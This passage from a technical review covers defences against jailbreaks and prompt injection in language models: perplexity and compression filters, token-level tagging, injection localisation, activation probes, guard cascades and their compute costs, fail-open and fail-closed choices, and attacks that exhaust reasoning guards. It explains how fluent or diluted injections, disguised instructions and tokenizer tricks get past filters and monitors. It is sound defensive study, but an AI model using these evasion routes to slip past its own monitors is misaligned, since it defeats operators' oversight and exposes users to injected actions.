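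*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) compared a whole-prompt filter with one that used ten-token windows. Each filter's threshold was the highest value found in a collection of harmful requests without attack strings. Both filters caught nearly every machine-made attack on five open models. On average, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%.

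When the attack was also optimised for low perplexity, nearly all the resulting strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. This optimisation also made the strings less effective as jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues still considered the false alarm rate too high for a filter that discards prompts, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences.

False alarms are a worse problem for long documents. The example document has 2,000 separate ten-token windows, so even a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per window would flag 86% of harmless documents of that length if errors were independent. In practice, a windowed filter picks out the strangest ten tokens in a document, and most long documents contain something unusual, such as a web address, a serial number or a list of names.

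### Fluent attacks and strange but harmless text

Later work supports using perplexity to detect gibberish. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), perplexity from a small model separated machine-optimised strings almost perfectly from real users' chatbot queries.

Fluent attacks are harder to detect with perplexity, because it measures how predictable the wording is, not the content of the request. In an email thread, a polite request to forward some invoices to a new address uses common words in a common order, so almost every token would be easy to predict. A change of subject can make the first few tokens surprising, but the loss falls once the model has the new subject as context.

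Attackers also adapted to perplexity filters. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), low-perplexity attacks drew more attention because so many defences filtered out high-perplexity prompts. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), documents altered to manipulate a search system had perplexity within the range of the original collection.

Harmless text can have a higher perplexity than these attacks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives the sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of 136.60, and that adding one letter raises it to 1,044.97. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the sentence with the typo but pass the polite request about invoices.

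The threshold also depends on the model that calculates the scores. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. *LatentBreak* (2025) adds that some models are better than others at exposing a suspicious passage through a local rise in perplexity. An operator who replaces the scoring model therefore has to choose and test a new threshold.

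Some false alarms disappear if the scoring model knows what is normal for the material. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies this to computer logs, in which it looks for traces of intruders. It uses a language model trained on normal logs and scores each new entry x given a context c from earlier entries:

conditional perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, c))

where T is the number of tokens in the entry. A line full of codes and numbers may surprise a general model, but it becomes predictable to a model that has processed thousands of similar lines. The method assumes that an intrusion changes the vocabulary, the syntax or the order of events. An injected instruction in ordinary English would probably stand out in such a log, but the same instruction in an email thread might not.

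### Repetition and compression

Padding is often repetitive, which makes it unusually easy to predict, unlike gibberish. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, prompts that ended in a row of exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18, far lower than the attacks. A filter that flags only high perplexity would not flag these prompts.

Repetition is easy to measure directly. One method counts how many runs of k tokens in a text are copies of an earlier run:

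repetition = 1 − (number of different runs)/(total number of runs)

If the 20,000-token document is a 50-token paragraph repeated 400 times, it contains 19,991 runs of ten tokens but at most 50 different ones, so more than 99% of the runs are repeats.

A compression program such as gzip gives a similar signal, because it replaces a repeated stretch with a short reference to the earlier copy. Ordinary English typically shrinks to between a third and a half of its size, while the repeated paragraph would shrink to less than 1%. But compression programs also have windows. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 8,000 tokens of English, so it can't match copies of a long block that are further apart than that.

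Many legitimate files are just as repetitive. Server logs record the same event every few seconds, exported tables repeat the same labels in each row, and source files in a large project may all start with the same licence notice. At the other extreme, passwords, encrypted data and file checksums barely compress at all and have high perplexity, much like a machine-made attack string. The table gives the typical pattern for each kind of text:

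| Text | Perplexity from a general model | How well it compresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prose | Moderate | Moderately |
| Fluent injected instruction | Moderate | Moderately |
| One paragraph repeated many times | Very low after the first copy | Extremely well |
| Server log or exported table | High at first, then lower | Very well |
| Machine-made attack string | High | Poorly |
| Keys, checksums and encrypted data | High | Poorly |

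Neither signal can distinguish an injected instruction from the prose around it or detect padding made from varied, ordinary text. The Wikipedia filler in SafetyNIAH, for example, would look normal on both.

Detecting repetition is more useful for preparing text to be scanned than for judging it. Suppose a 100-token harmful passage sits among copies of the same 50-token paragraph. The passage is 0.5% of a 20,000-token document, but if the system keeps only one copy of the paragraph, it becomes two-thirds of the remaining text. Removing duplicates can change the meaning of a table or a log, so the system should scan both the original and the shortened copy. If both scans are clean, it should send the original to the main model.

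### Marking suspicious tokens

A filter that scores individual tokens can also report where the suspicious text is, so the system can remove that passage and keep the rest of the document. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* locates machine-generated attack strings in this way. The method compares each token's probability under a language model with its probability under a uniform distribution. It also takes neighbouring tokens into account, because these attacks tend to form an unbroken run of tokens.

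A simplified version shows how the neighbours help. The detector labels every token normal or suspicious and chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ (cost of each token under its label) + λ × (number of label changes)

A token labelled normal adds its usual loss to the total, a token labelled suspicious adds a flat 5, and each label change adds λ, which is 10. Labelling the 20-token string as suspicious lowers the total by 3 per token, or 60 in all, but adds 20 for the two label changes. Labelling the rare surname as suspicious lowers the total by only 10 and also adds 20, so the detector labels it normal. A ten-token window has no such safeguard against being flagged for a single odd word.

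This still doesn't help with fluent instructions. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a classifier to mark the tokens of any instruction addressed to an AI system, whether malicious or not. The system deletes the marked tokens from web pages, emails and other tool results before the main model receives them. In an email, for example, it deletes a sentence telling the recipient's email assistant to forward bank statements but keeps a request that the recipient pay a bill by Friday.

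Because the classifier doesn't have to judge intent, it can learn from ordinary data. The first version was trained on 4,000 samples from two public datasets, in which GPT-4 marked the instructions. Manual checks found fewer than 5% of samples mislabelled. A second version, CommandSans\*, was also trained on 5,431 artificial tool results that contained attacks, with random characters and tags added to make it more robust. Both are versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a 279-million-parameter model that can classify text but can't follow instructions, which makes it harder for an injection to take over the filter.

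The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo and on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in several kinds of document.

| Test | No defence | CommandSans | CommandSans\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.67% | 5.80% | 3.48% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.95% | 1.16% | 0.74% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 2.53% | 0.84% |
| BIPIA, emails | 68.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
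| BIPIA, tables | 63.0% | 11.0% | 45.0% |
| BIPIA, code | 35.5% | 35.0% | 33.0% |

CommandSans\* did better on AgentDojo but much worse on BIPIA's emails and tables, possibly because the artificial attacks in its training data resemble AgentDojo's more than BIPIA's. In the code tests, the classifier removed the injected instructions but left the malicious code that came with them, so the attacks still worked.

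The team also invited experts to attack an email agent that the first version protected. In 360 attempts, the experts found two ways past the protection. One exploited how the tokenizer splits words, and CommandSans\* stopped all the attacks of this kind that had succeeded. The other disguised the instruction as a different kind of text, which remains a weakness of any detector that looks for instructions.

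### What removal does to harmless text

Removing tokens reduces usefulness less than blocking whole documents. With no attacks under way, GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence, 74% with CommandSans, and only 7% with a detector that blocked every suspicious tool result. Das and colleagues report no significant loss of usefulness with CommandSans, though Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% (77 of 97 tasks) to 68% (66 tasks). Since GPT-4o completed five more tasks with CommandSans than without a defence, at least some of these differences are probably due to chance.

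Another benchmark, SEP, allows a closer check because a clean copy of each text exists. After the marked tokens were deleted, 82% of the texts matched the clean copy exactly. The other 18% had lost harmless words or kept some of the injected ones. In a contract, losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning. A classifier that wrongly marked only 0.1% of harmless tokens would still delete about 20 from the example document.

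*PARSE* (2026), which presents a rival method for professional documents, suggests that CommandSans might mistake legal or financial wording such as "shall" or "management directs" for instructions, but does not test this hypothesis. It also points out that nobody appears to have tested token tagging on attacks that imitate a profession's language and contain no recognisable instruction.

Token-level labels don't remove the limit on the scanned window. XLM-RoBERTa processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so the system still has to split a long document. The labels can't dilute one another, but the classifier may need text from the next chunk to tell whether a sentence addresses a person or a machine.

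### Searching for a passage after an alarm

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, start with a document that a detector has already flagged and search for the injected part in three steps:

1. **Split the text.** The method starts a new segment wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next.
2. **Find the instructions.** It looks for the shortest opening stretch of the document that a detector flags, marks the last segment of that stretch as injected and sets it aside. It then repeats the search until the detector passes what remains.
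3. **Find the accompanying data.** An attack may include material for the injected task, such as a text to classify, which doesn't look like an instruction. The method examines the segments after each instruction and removes those that make the following text less likely according to a small language model.

The second step compensates for a weak detector by joining segments, so that the detector scores more of the instruction at once. A standard detector missed 81% of the injected segments when it scored them separately, and a version adapted to short segments still missed 63%.

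On short texts, Jia and colleagues found nearly all the injected words and removed few harmless ones. The results on AgentDojo were more mixed:

| AgentDojo environment | Injected words found | Removed words that were injected | Attack success before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 96% | 98% | 65% | 0% |
| Travel | 94% | 86% | 54% | 6% |
| Slack | 73% | 97% | 92% | 5% |
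| Workspace | 90% | 86% | 23% | 6% |

In the Slack tests, the method left more than a quarter of the injected words in place, but attacks rarely succeeded because it had removed the essential part. In the Travel and Workspace tests, about one in seven words it removed was harmless.

The search may be less reliable in long documents. It repeatedly halves the range in which the injected segment could be, so it needs only about ten checks for 1,000 segments. This works only if a stretch that the detector flags stays flagged when more text is added. But the added text can dilute the injection, which may turn the verdict back to "safe" and send the search to the wrong part of the document. That could be one reason why Liu's team, testing the same defence on research papers, found that attacks succeeded more often in longer texts.

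Other removal methods use different evidence. *PISanitizer*, for example, looks for peaks in attention. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes SONAR, which checks whether each outside sentence agrees with or contradicts the developer's trusted instructions and removes those it identifies as malicious. The paper reports near-zero attack success with little delay. SONAR might catch an unusual instruction that a tagger misses, but an injection that fits the assigned task would be harder to separate from legitimate content.

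### Probes on the main model's activations

All these filters process the text separately from the main model. A probe instead uses the activations that the main model computes as it processes the input, which are long lists of numbers, one list per token at each layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score_j = w · x_j

Here x_j is the activation for token j and w is the list of weights. A positive score might indicate harm, and a negative score might indicate safety. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on a set of examples.

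A probe avoids the mismatch between the filter's window and the main model's because it uses the same tokenizer and can score an activation for every token the main model processes. If it scores all of them, truncation can't hide a passage from it.

The probe still needs a pooling rule to turn thousands of token scores into a single score. If 20 tokens score 0.9 and the other 19,980 score 0.01, the mean is (20 × 0.9 + 19,980 × 0.01)/20,000 = 0.011, almost the same as for a harmless document. The maximum is 0.9, but one misjudged token can produce a maximum that high.

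Attention pooling learns which tokens should count more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, a small neural network first converts each activation x_j to a shorter list y_j. Each part of the probe, called a head, then calculates

pooled score = Σ exp(q · y_j) × (v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j)

where v determines a token's score and q determines its weight. The probe adds up the results from its heads.

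The following table applies several rules to invented scores. The short prompt has 100 tokens and the long document has 20,000, and each contains 20 harmful tokens. The harmless document also has 20,000 tokens, one of which scores 0.95 by mistake. In the attention pooling row, a suspicious token counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one.

| Pooling rule | Short prompt with harm | Long document with harm | Long harmless document with one odd token |
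| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Attention | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Highest running average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The running average gives equal weight to each new score and the previous average, so an isolated high score moves the average only halfway towards it. A ten-token mean dampens the score much more. Attention pooling works well on the short prompt, but the long document has so many ordinary tokens that they outweigh the suspicious ones. A threshold of 0.5, chosen on short prompts, would miss the attack in the long document.

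### From short inputs to long ones

The tests on Gemini followed this pattern. The attention probe trained only on short inputs missed 9.98% of short attacks but most of the long ones. The paper says in one place that attention pooling causes too many false alarms on long inputs, but it caused none in these tests.

Taking the maximum token score caused the opposite error, false positives. One design added up the highest token score from each of 20 heads. It caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of long harmless inputs.

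Kramár's team settled on a probe that takes the highest attention-weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, to test about 2,500 designs. It arrived at rules based on maximums without being prompted to, though its search used some long inputs as feedback. The table compares these probes with a running-average probe and with three Gemini models used as ordinary classifiers. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to disguise their purpose.

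| Classifier | False alarms on long inputs | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected probe (ten-token average) | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve's best probe | 1.72% | 4.76% | 27.61% |
| Running-average probe | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.42% | 33.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% | 41.76% |

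The selected probe missed fewer long attacks than any of the Gemini classifiers but raised more false alarms. It did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long inputs, without needing that compute-intensive training. The selected probe's overall error was 2.64% and the attention probe's was 2.38%, on a measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

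Small differences in the table may be chance. The miss rates on long attacks match whole numbers of misses out of 231, so the gap between 3.03% and 1.73% is probably three inputs. Results also varied with the random starting point of training. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

Even with a good pooling rule, the selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns and 42.46% of disguised attacks. According to the paper, its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The main tests all concern requests for help with cyberattacks, and the probes examine the input but not the response. Even so, Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, where they can also serve as the first stage of a cascade because they use little compute.

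Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used a simpler pooling rule on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe takes only the last token's activation in the final layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and classifies it with a network of 12.6 million parameters. Its F1 score was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, three collections of harmful and harmless text. Earlier papers reported F1 scores of 84.4% on BeaverTails and 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0 for WildGuard, which is more than 500 times as large as the probe.

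These results are weak evidence about long inputs, because the study did not test length. A last-token probe can detect a harmful passage only if the main model carried information about it forward to the last token, and that information is more likely to be lost over a long stretch of filler. Ronchetti's results suggest that this loss matters, since detection on long prompts improved when the filter sampled activations throughout the text.

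The high score on WildJailbreak also comes from plain requests, because Khatri and colleagues left out that collection's disguised jailbreaks. They plan to study adversarial attacks later. They argue that an outside attacker can't easily counter a signal inside the main model. The Gemini tests give reason to doubt this, because attackers can change the activations by rewording the text, even without seeing them.

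Only someone who can read a model's activations can use a probe on it. The developer of a closed model can read them, and so can anyone who runs an open model, but a company that buys access over the internet normally receives only the model's output. A probe also has to match its main model, because different models represent the same text with different numbers. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether their probe transfers to other models, so an operator who upgrades the main model should expect to train and test the probe again.

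## The cost of scanning and what happens when the budget runs out

Operators who can't use a probe have to run a separate filter that processes the same text again, which takes more computation as the input gets longer. If the input is long enough, the filter reaches a limit, such as a timeout or a token cap, and the operator has to decide what to do with text the filter hasn't finished checking.

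### Small classifiers run on many windows

A small classifier does about the same amount of work for every full window. If N is the number of windows, k the number that run at the same time and t the time for one, then

delay = ceil(N/k) × t

At an assumed 20 milliseconds per window, close to the 19.3 that Meta measured for its smaller Prompt Guard, the 44 windows of the 20,000-token document take 880 ms in sequence. Running eight at once takes six rounds, or 120 ms. The total work stays the same, so the operator needs more hardware to get the shorter delay. The formula assumes that running eight windows together doesn't slow any of them down.

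The table extends this to other lengths. The filter prices use Groq's rate for the larger Prompt Guard, $0.04 per million tokens, and count overlapping tokens twice. The last column is the price of the same input for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Input | Windows | Delay in sequence | Delay, eight at once | Filter price | Main model's input price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510 tokens | 1 | 20 ms | 20 ms | $0.00002 | $0.002 |
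| 20,000 tokens | 44 | 880 ms | 120 ms | $0.0009 | $0.08 |
| 65,536 tokens | 143 | 2.9 s | 360 ms | $0.003 | $0.26 |
| 922,000 tokens | 2,005 | 40 s | 5 s | $0.04 | $3.69 |

Because the filter is so cheap, delay is likely to be a tighter limit than cost. The delay depends heavily on the classifier. At the 92.4 ms per window that Meta measured for the larger Prompt Guard, scanning the example document's windows one after another takes about 4.1 seconds.

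Published timings for the same classifier differ by a factor of more than 20. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports just over 9 ms for Llama Prompt Guard 2 on an H100, a newer graphics processor than the A100 Meta used, and *DeepContext* (2026) reports 4 ms for the larger version. Hardware explains part of the difference, but input length probably matters more, because Meta timed full 512-token windows and many benchmark prompts are much shorter. An operator who expects long documents should time full windows on the service's hardware.

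### Generative guards run once

A generative guard with a long enough window processes the whole input in one pass and then writes its verdict. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. An 8-billion-parameter guard needs about 320 trillion operations for the 20,000-token document, while an 86-million-parameter classifier needs about 3.8 trillion for all 44 windows.

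The rule leaves out attention, which compares tokens in pairs. One pass over 20,000 tokens involves about 200 million pairs, while the 44 short windows involve about 11 million. Doubling the document's length quadruples the pairs in the single pass but only doubles those in the windows.

A guard can process many input tokens in parallel, but it writes its output one token at a time. A one-word verdict takes little time, but a written analysis can take longer than processing the input. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which write short verdicts, take more than 57 ms per input. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each tool call an agent makes and writes an average of 195.5 tokens per check, which takes 599.9 ms. With 4.22 calls per task, the checks add 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

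Reasoning slows a guard further. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard that generates arguments for and against a "safe" verdict before deciding handled 1.51 prompts per second, compared with 15.02 for a version without reasoning. The paper also cites earlier work in which free-form reasoning increased the delay by 170.7%, while reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 34.9%.

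Output filters add processing time for every token the main model writes. *ADTGuard* (2026) measured about 2.3 ms per generated token for a monitor that checks a response as it appears, or roughly 2.4 seconds for a 1,024-token answer. The time per token hardly changed as the prompt grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens, but the longest of those prompts is only a tenth as long as the example document.

Some of this delay can overlap with the main model's work. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested a guard that ran on a second graphics processor while the main model wrote a 200-token answer. The guard's verdict was always ready before the answer, so it added no delay, though it still used the extra processor. The main model in those tests worked on encrypted text, which is slow and gives the guard more time to finish.

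Running the filter alongside the main model is safe only if the system holds back the answer until the filter's verdict arrives and the model does nothing irreversible in the meantime. An agent could send an email before the filter flags the instruction that prompted it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes the filter Uber uses for its customer-facing agents, concludes that checks which can block a request can't run asynchronously with the agent. These checks therefore add to every user's wait.

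### When a check can't finish

A check can fail to finish because the input is too long, the filter is overloaded or the service is down. The operator has five main options:

| What the system does | Security cost | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails open | Unscanned text reaches the main model, which keeps all its tools | None at the time |
| Fails closed | None from unscanned text | Legitimate users lose the task, and an attacker who can overload the filter can stop the service |
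| Queues the input for later | None while the text waits | Delay, which grows without limit if inputs arrive faster than the filter can scan them |
| Asks a person | Depends on what the person can see and how carefully they check | Staff time, and a stalled task if nobody is watching |
| Continues without tools or sensitive data | The answer may still be false or harmful | Tasks that need the tools or the data can't be completed |

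**Failing open** is easy to overlook because users notice nothing. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an example. The platform, formerly called Vertex AI, gives companies access to Gemini models and can send prompts and responses to Model Armor for screening. If Model Armor isn't available in the region, can't be reached or has an internal error, the platform skips the screening and continues with the request. Google Cloud warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

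Other faults in the same integration produce an error. In blocking mode the platform still reports permission and quota problems, and a request fails if the region that handles it doesn't have the operator's screening template. An operator who tests only with a missing template could wrongly conclude that the whole integration fails closed.

An application that calls Model Armor directly can check for EXECUTION_SKIPPED, but replies from the integrated service don't include detailed results for each filter. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-software company Promptfoo, notes that a normal reply doesn't prove that screening took place. It recommends turning on logging and counting skipped and failed scans separately from clean ones. If an unscreened prompt would be unacceptable, the application can call Model Armor directly and contact the main model only after a completed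 scan.

**Failing closed** keeps unscanned text out, but it can block so much legitimate work that operators turn it off. LiteLLM's *Model Armor* documents a gateway that by default blocks attachments over Model Armor's 4 MB limit. It also blocks attachments sent as links to files stored elsewhere, because the gateway never receives their contents. Google recommends such links, so the gateway would reject ordinary files from a company that follows its advice. Changing the `fail_on_error` setting lets these files through unscanned, along with oversized and unreadable attachments.

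**Queueing** suits work that can wait, such as screening files overnight before an agent uses them, but it only helps with temporary peaks. Eight processors at 20 ms per window can scan about 9.1 copies of the example document per second. If ten arrive every second, the queue grows to about 3,300 documents after an hour, and a new arrival then waits six minutes. The system also needs a maximum waiting time and a rule for documents that exceed it, so queueing only postpones the choice between the other options.

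Human review works when few documents need it. If a service sends 1% of its 10,000 daily documents to a reviewer who needs five minutes for each, the reviews take more than eight hours a day. An attacker can add to that workload, and a tired reviewer may approve documents without checking them carefully.

A request for approval can also be weaker than the rule it replaces. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reported in 2026 that a limit meant to save processing costs had weakened how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enforced users' deny rules. Adversa AI added in an update on 4 April that Anthropic appears to have fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90. A copy of Anthropic's release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, lists a fix for "deny-rule degradation", but under checks for PowerShell, a command-line tool, so the link to this flaw is Adversa AI's inference.

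Anthropic has since tightened related checks. *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that a command longer than 10,000 characters now always needs a person's approval. Simple prohibitions take little compute to check, so a system can apply them to the whole input before it limits the analysis that takes more. A person should then decide only about actions that no rule forbids.

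**Continuing with fewer permissions** lets the user get an answer while limiting what an injected instruction can do. The system can turn off the main model's tools and withhold private files that the model might otherwise reveal. These restrictions have to last as long as the unscanned text stays in the conversation, because the model can act on that text as soon as the system restores its tools.

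### The cost of a cascade

A cascade uses a cheap filter for every input and a more expensive one only for those that look suspicious. If the first stage costs c1, the second costs c2, and the first sends a share p of inputs to the second, then

expected cost = c1 + p × c2

Suppose the first stage uses 0.02 units of compute per input, the second uses 1, and 5% of inputs go on to the second stage. The average is 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.07 units, or 7% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. If an attacker's inputs always look suspicious, each one goes through both stages and uses 1.02 units, slightly more than the second stage alone.

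The attacker doesn't need to control much of the traffic to have an effect:

| Share of inputs that always trigger the second stage | Average cost per input | Compared with normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.07 | 1 time |
| 10% | 0.165 | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 0.545 | 7.8 times |
| 100% | 1.02 | 14.6 times |

Long documents can increase the compute used for scanning even without an attacker. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless windows, and a single flag sends the whole document to the second stage. With 44 windows and independent errors, about 90% of harmless documents would reach the second stage, and the cascade would save very little. If the compute figures above apply to each window, a document would use an average of 40.3 units, compared with 44 for the second stage alone. Sending only the flagged windows would cut that to 3.1, but the second stage would not receive the text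 around each window, including any related passage the first stage had not flagged.

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Dilution makes this worse if the first stage misses diluted passages that the second might have caught. Developers can set a low threshold for the first stage because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, but a lower threshold also raises p, the share of inputs sent to the second stage.

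### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives detailed figures for the compute used by a cascade of this kind. It describes successive versions of a system that blocks jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The older design had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response alone. Attackers got past it by spreading a request through harmless text or by having the main model disguise its answer. The team replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response as the main model writes it, together with the prompt. The new system was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute.

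The team then put a smaller classifier, which uses about a third as much compute, in front of an updated exchange classifier. The smaller classifier passed about 10% of traffic on to the updated one. The formula gives a relative compute of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, of which the first stage accounts for 77%, the same share the paper reports. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The updated classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

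Because most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, the final version replaced that stage with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them worked better than either alone on stored jailbreak attempts, probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

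| System | Cost relative to the older design | Refusals on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The percentages in the cost column are relative to other filters, not to the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the older design, reported 23.7% extra computation in its published version, and Cunningham and colleagues cite 23%.

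If the older design in the table has a similar overhead, the final version adds less than 1% to the main model's computation.

How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations. Their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. The jailbreak rates are also uncertain, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one serious jailbreaks. The drop in computation is much larger than the change in either rate.

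The final design also limits how much extra compute an attacker can force by triggering the second stage every time. Nearly all its compute goes to the 5.5% of traffic that reaches that stage, so sending all traffic there would multiply its compute by about 18, to roughly 64% of the older design's. Anthropic could presumably handle that. The paper provides weaker evidence about very long inputs, because its tests of the probe on stored jailbreaks used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens.

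### Attacks on the filter's capacity

An attacker can also try to make a filter unavailable. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could exploit false alarms to block legitimate users' requests. Reasoning guards add another risk, because the text they check can affect how much they write.

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models and found that text planted in material an agent retrieved made the guards' reasoning 13 to 63 times longer. In tests with complete agent systems, the worst delay was 148 times the normal one, and a single check took more than 12 minutes. When several agents shared one guard, throughput fell by 23.3%, and agents working on harmless tasks waited 113 to 146 seconds.

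The team also tested a 30-second timeout on a shopping agent with ten tasks:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s |
| Attack, timeout fails open | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s |
| Attack, timeout fails closed | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could be due to chance, so the individual actions are more informative. When the system failed open on a timeout, the agent submitted a payment without a completed safety check. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. The average delay was longest when the system failed closed, well above the timeout, and the paper doesn't explain why.

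A cap on the guard's output has the same weakness, because a guard that reaches the cap before giving its verdict leaves the system without one. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that a cap only shifts the failure. A cap still keeps a 12-minute check from delaying other users, so it is worth having if the system falls back to something safer than full access.

They also report that more capable guards can produce longer loops, but their results are mixed. In one comparison, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, by a factor of 27.6 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 6.9. Many of the models they tested are old as of late 2026, so the exact factors may not apply to current ones.

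Filters with a fixed amount of output avoid this problem. A scoring classifier does the same amount of computation for a full window whatever the text contains. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a reasoning guard, which works through a fixed number of internal steps instead of writing out its reasoning. An attacker shouldn't be able to increase the number of steps, but can still make both filters do more computation by sending longer inputs.

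### Quotas, caching and spare capacity

The defence that takes the least computation is a length quota that the system applies before any heavy processing. Uber's filter accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and Pal and colleagues report that it rejected 2.1% of prompts before they reached a graphics processor. At 5 to 50 requests per second, the median delay was 19 to 25 ms, and 90% of checks finished within about 60 ms. A quota that low suits short customer requests, but it would reject the 20,000-token document. A document service needs a higher quota, perhaps with a separate queue for the longest files.

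A token budget per user stops someone from getting around a length quota by sending many inputs just below it, as long as the budget counts every token the filter processes, including overlaps, retries and second-stage checks. A budget of one million filter tokens per hour would cover about 45 copies of the example document.

In an indirect injection, however, the attacker's text uses up the victim's budget. One long web page could exhaust the budget of every user whose agent opens it. The system also needs limits for each website, sender or file, so that it can stop scanning one source without cutting off the user.

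Parallel scanning reduces the wait but not the total work. The system can save some work by cancelling the remaining windows as soon as one is flagged, but harmless documents, which are usually the great majority, still need a full scan.

Caching reduces the work when the same text would otherwise be scanned more than once. In a conversation of 50 turns with 400 tokens each, a filter that rescans the whole history on every turn processes 510,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 20,000. If the system stores the score of each window, it needs to scan only the windows that contain new text. *DeepContext* instead carries forward a compact summary of earlier turns, taking an average of 19 ms per turn.

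A cached result is valid only for the exact text and filter version that produced it. The system should identify text by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any character does, and discard old results when the filter changes. It should never store a timeout as a clean result. Caching does little against an attacker, who can change a few characters to force a new scan. Inserting text at the start of a document shifts every later window, so those windows must be scanned again.

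Operators therefore have to plan capacity without counting on the cache. If r is the number of requests per second, N_max the most windows that one request can need, and t the time per window, then

processors needed = r × N_max × t

Suppose a service receives ten requests per second, of which 99% fit in one window and 1% are 20,000-token documents. At 20 ms per window, scanning keeps one processor busy 29% of the time on average. If the long documents grow to 922,000 tokens, the service needs more than four processors. If every request is that long, it needs 401. A quota of 20,000 tokens per request lowers the worst case to nine processors, which many operators could keep available.

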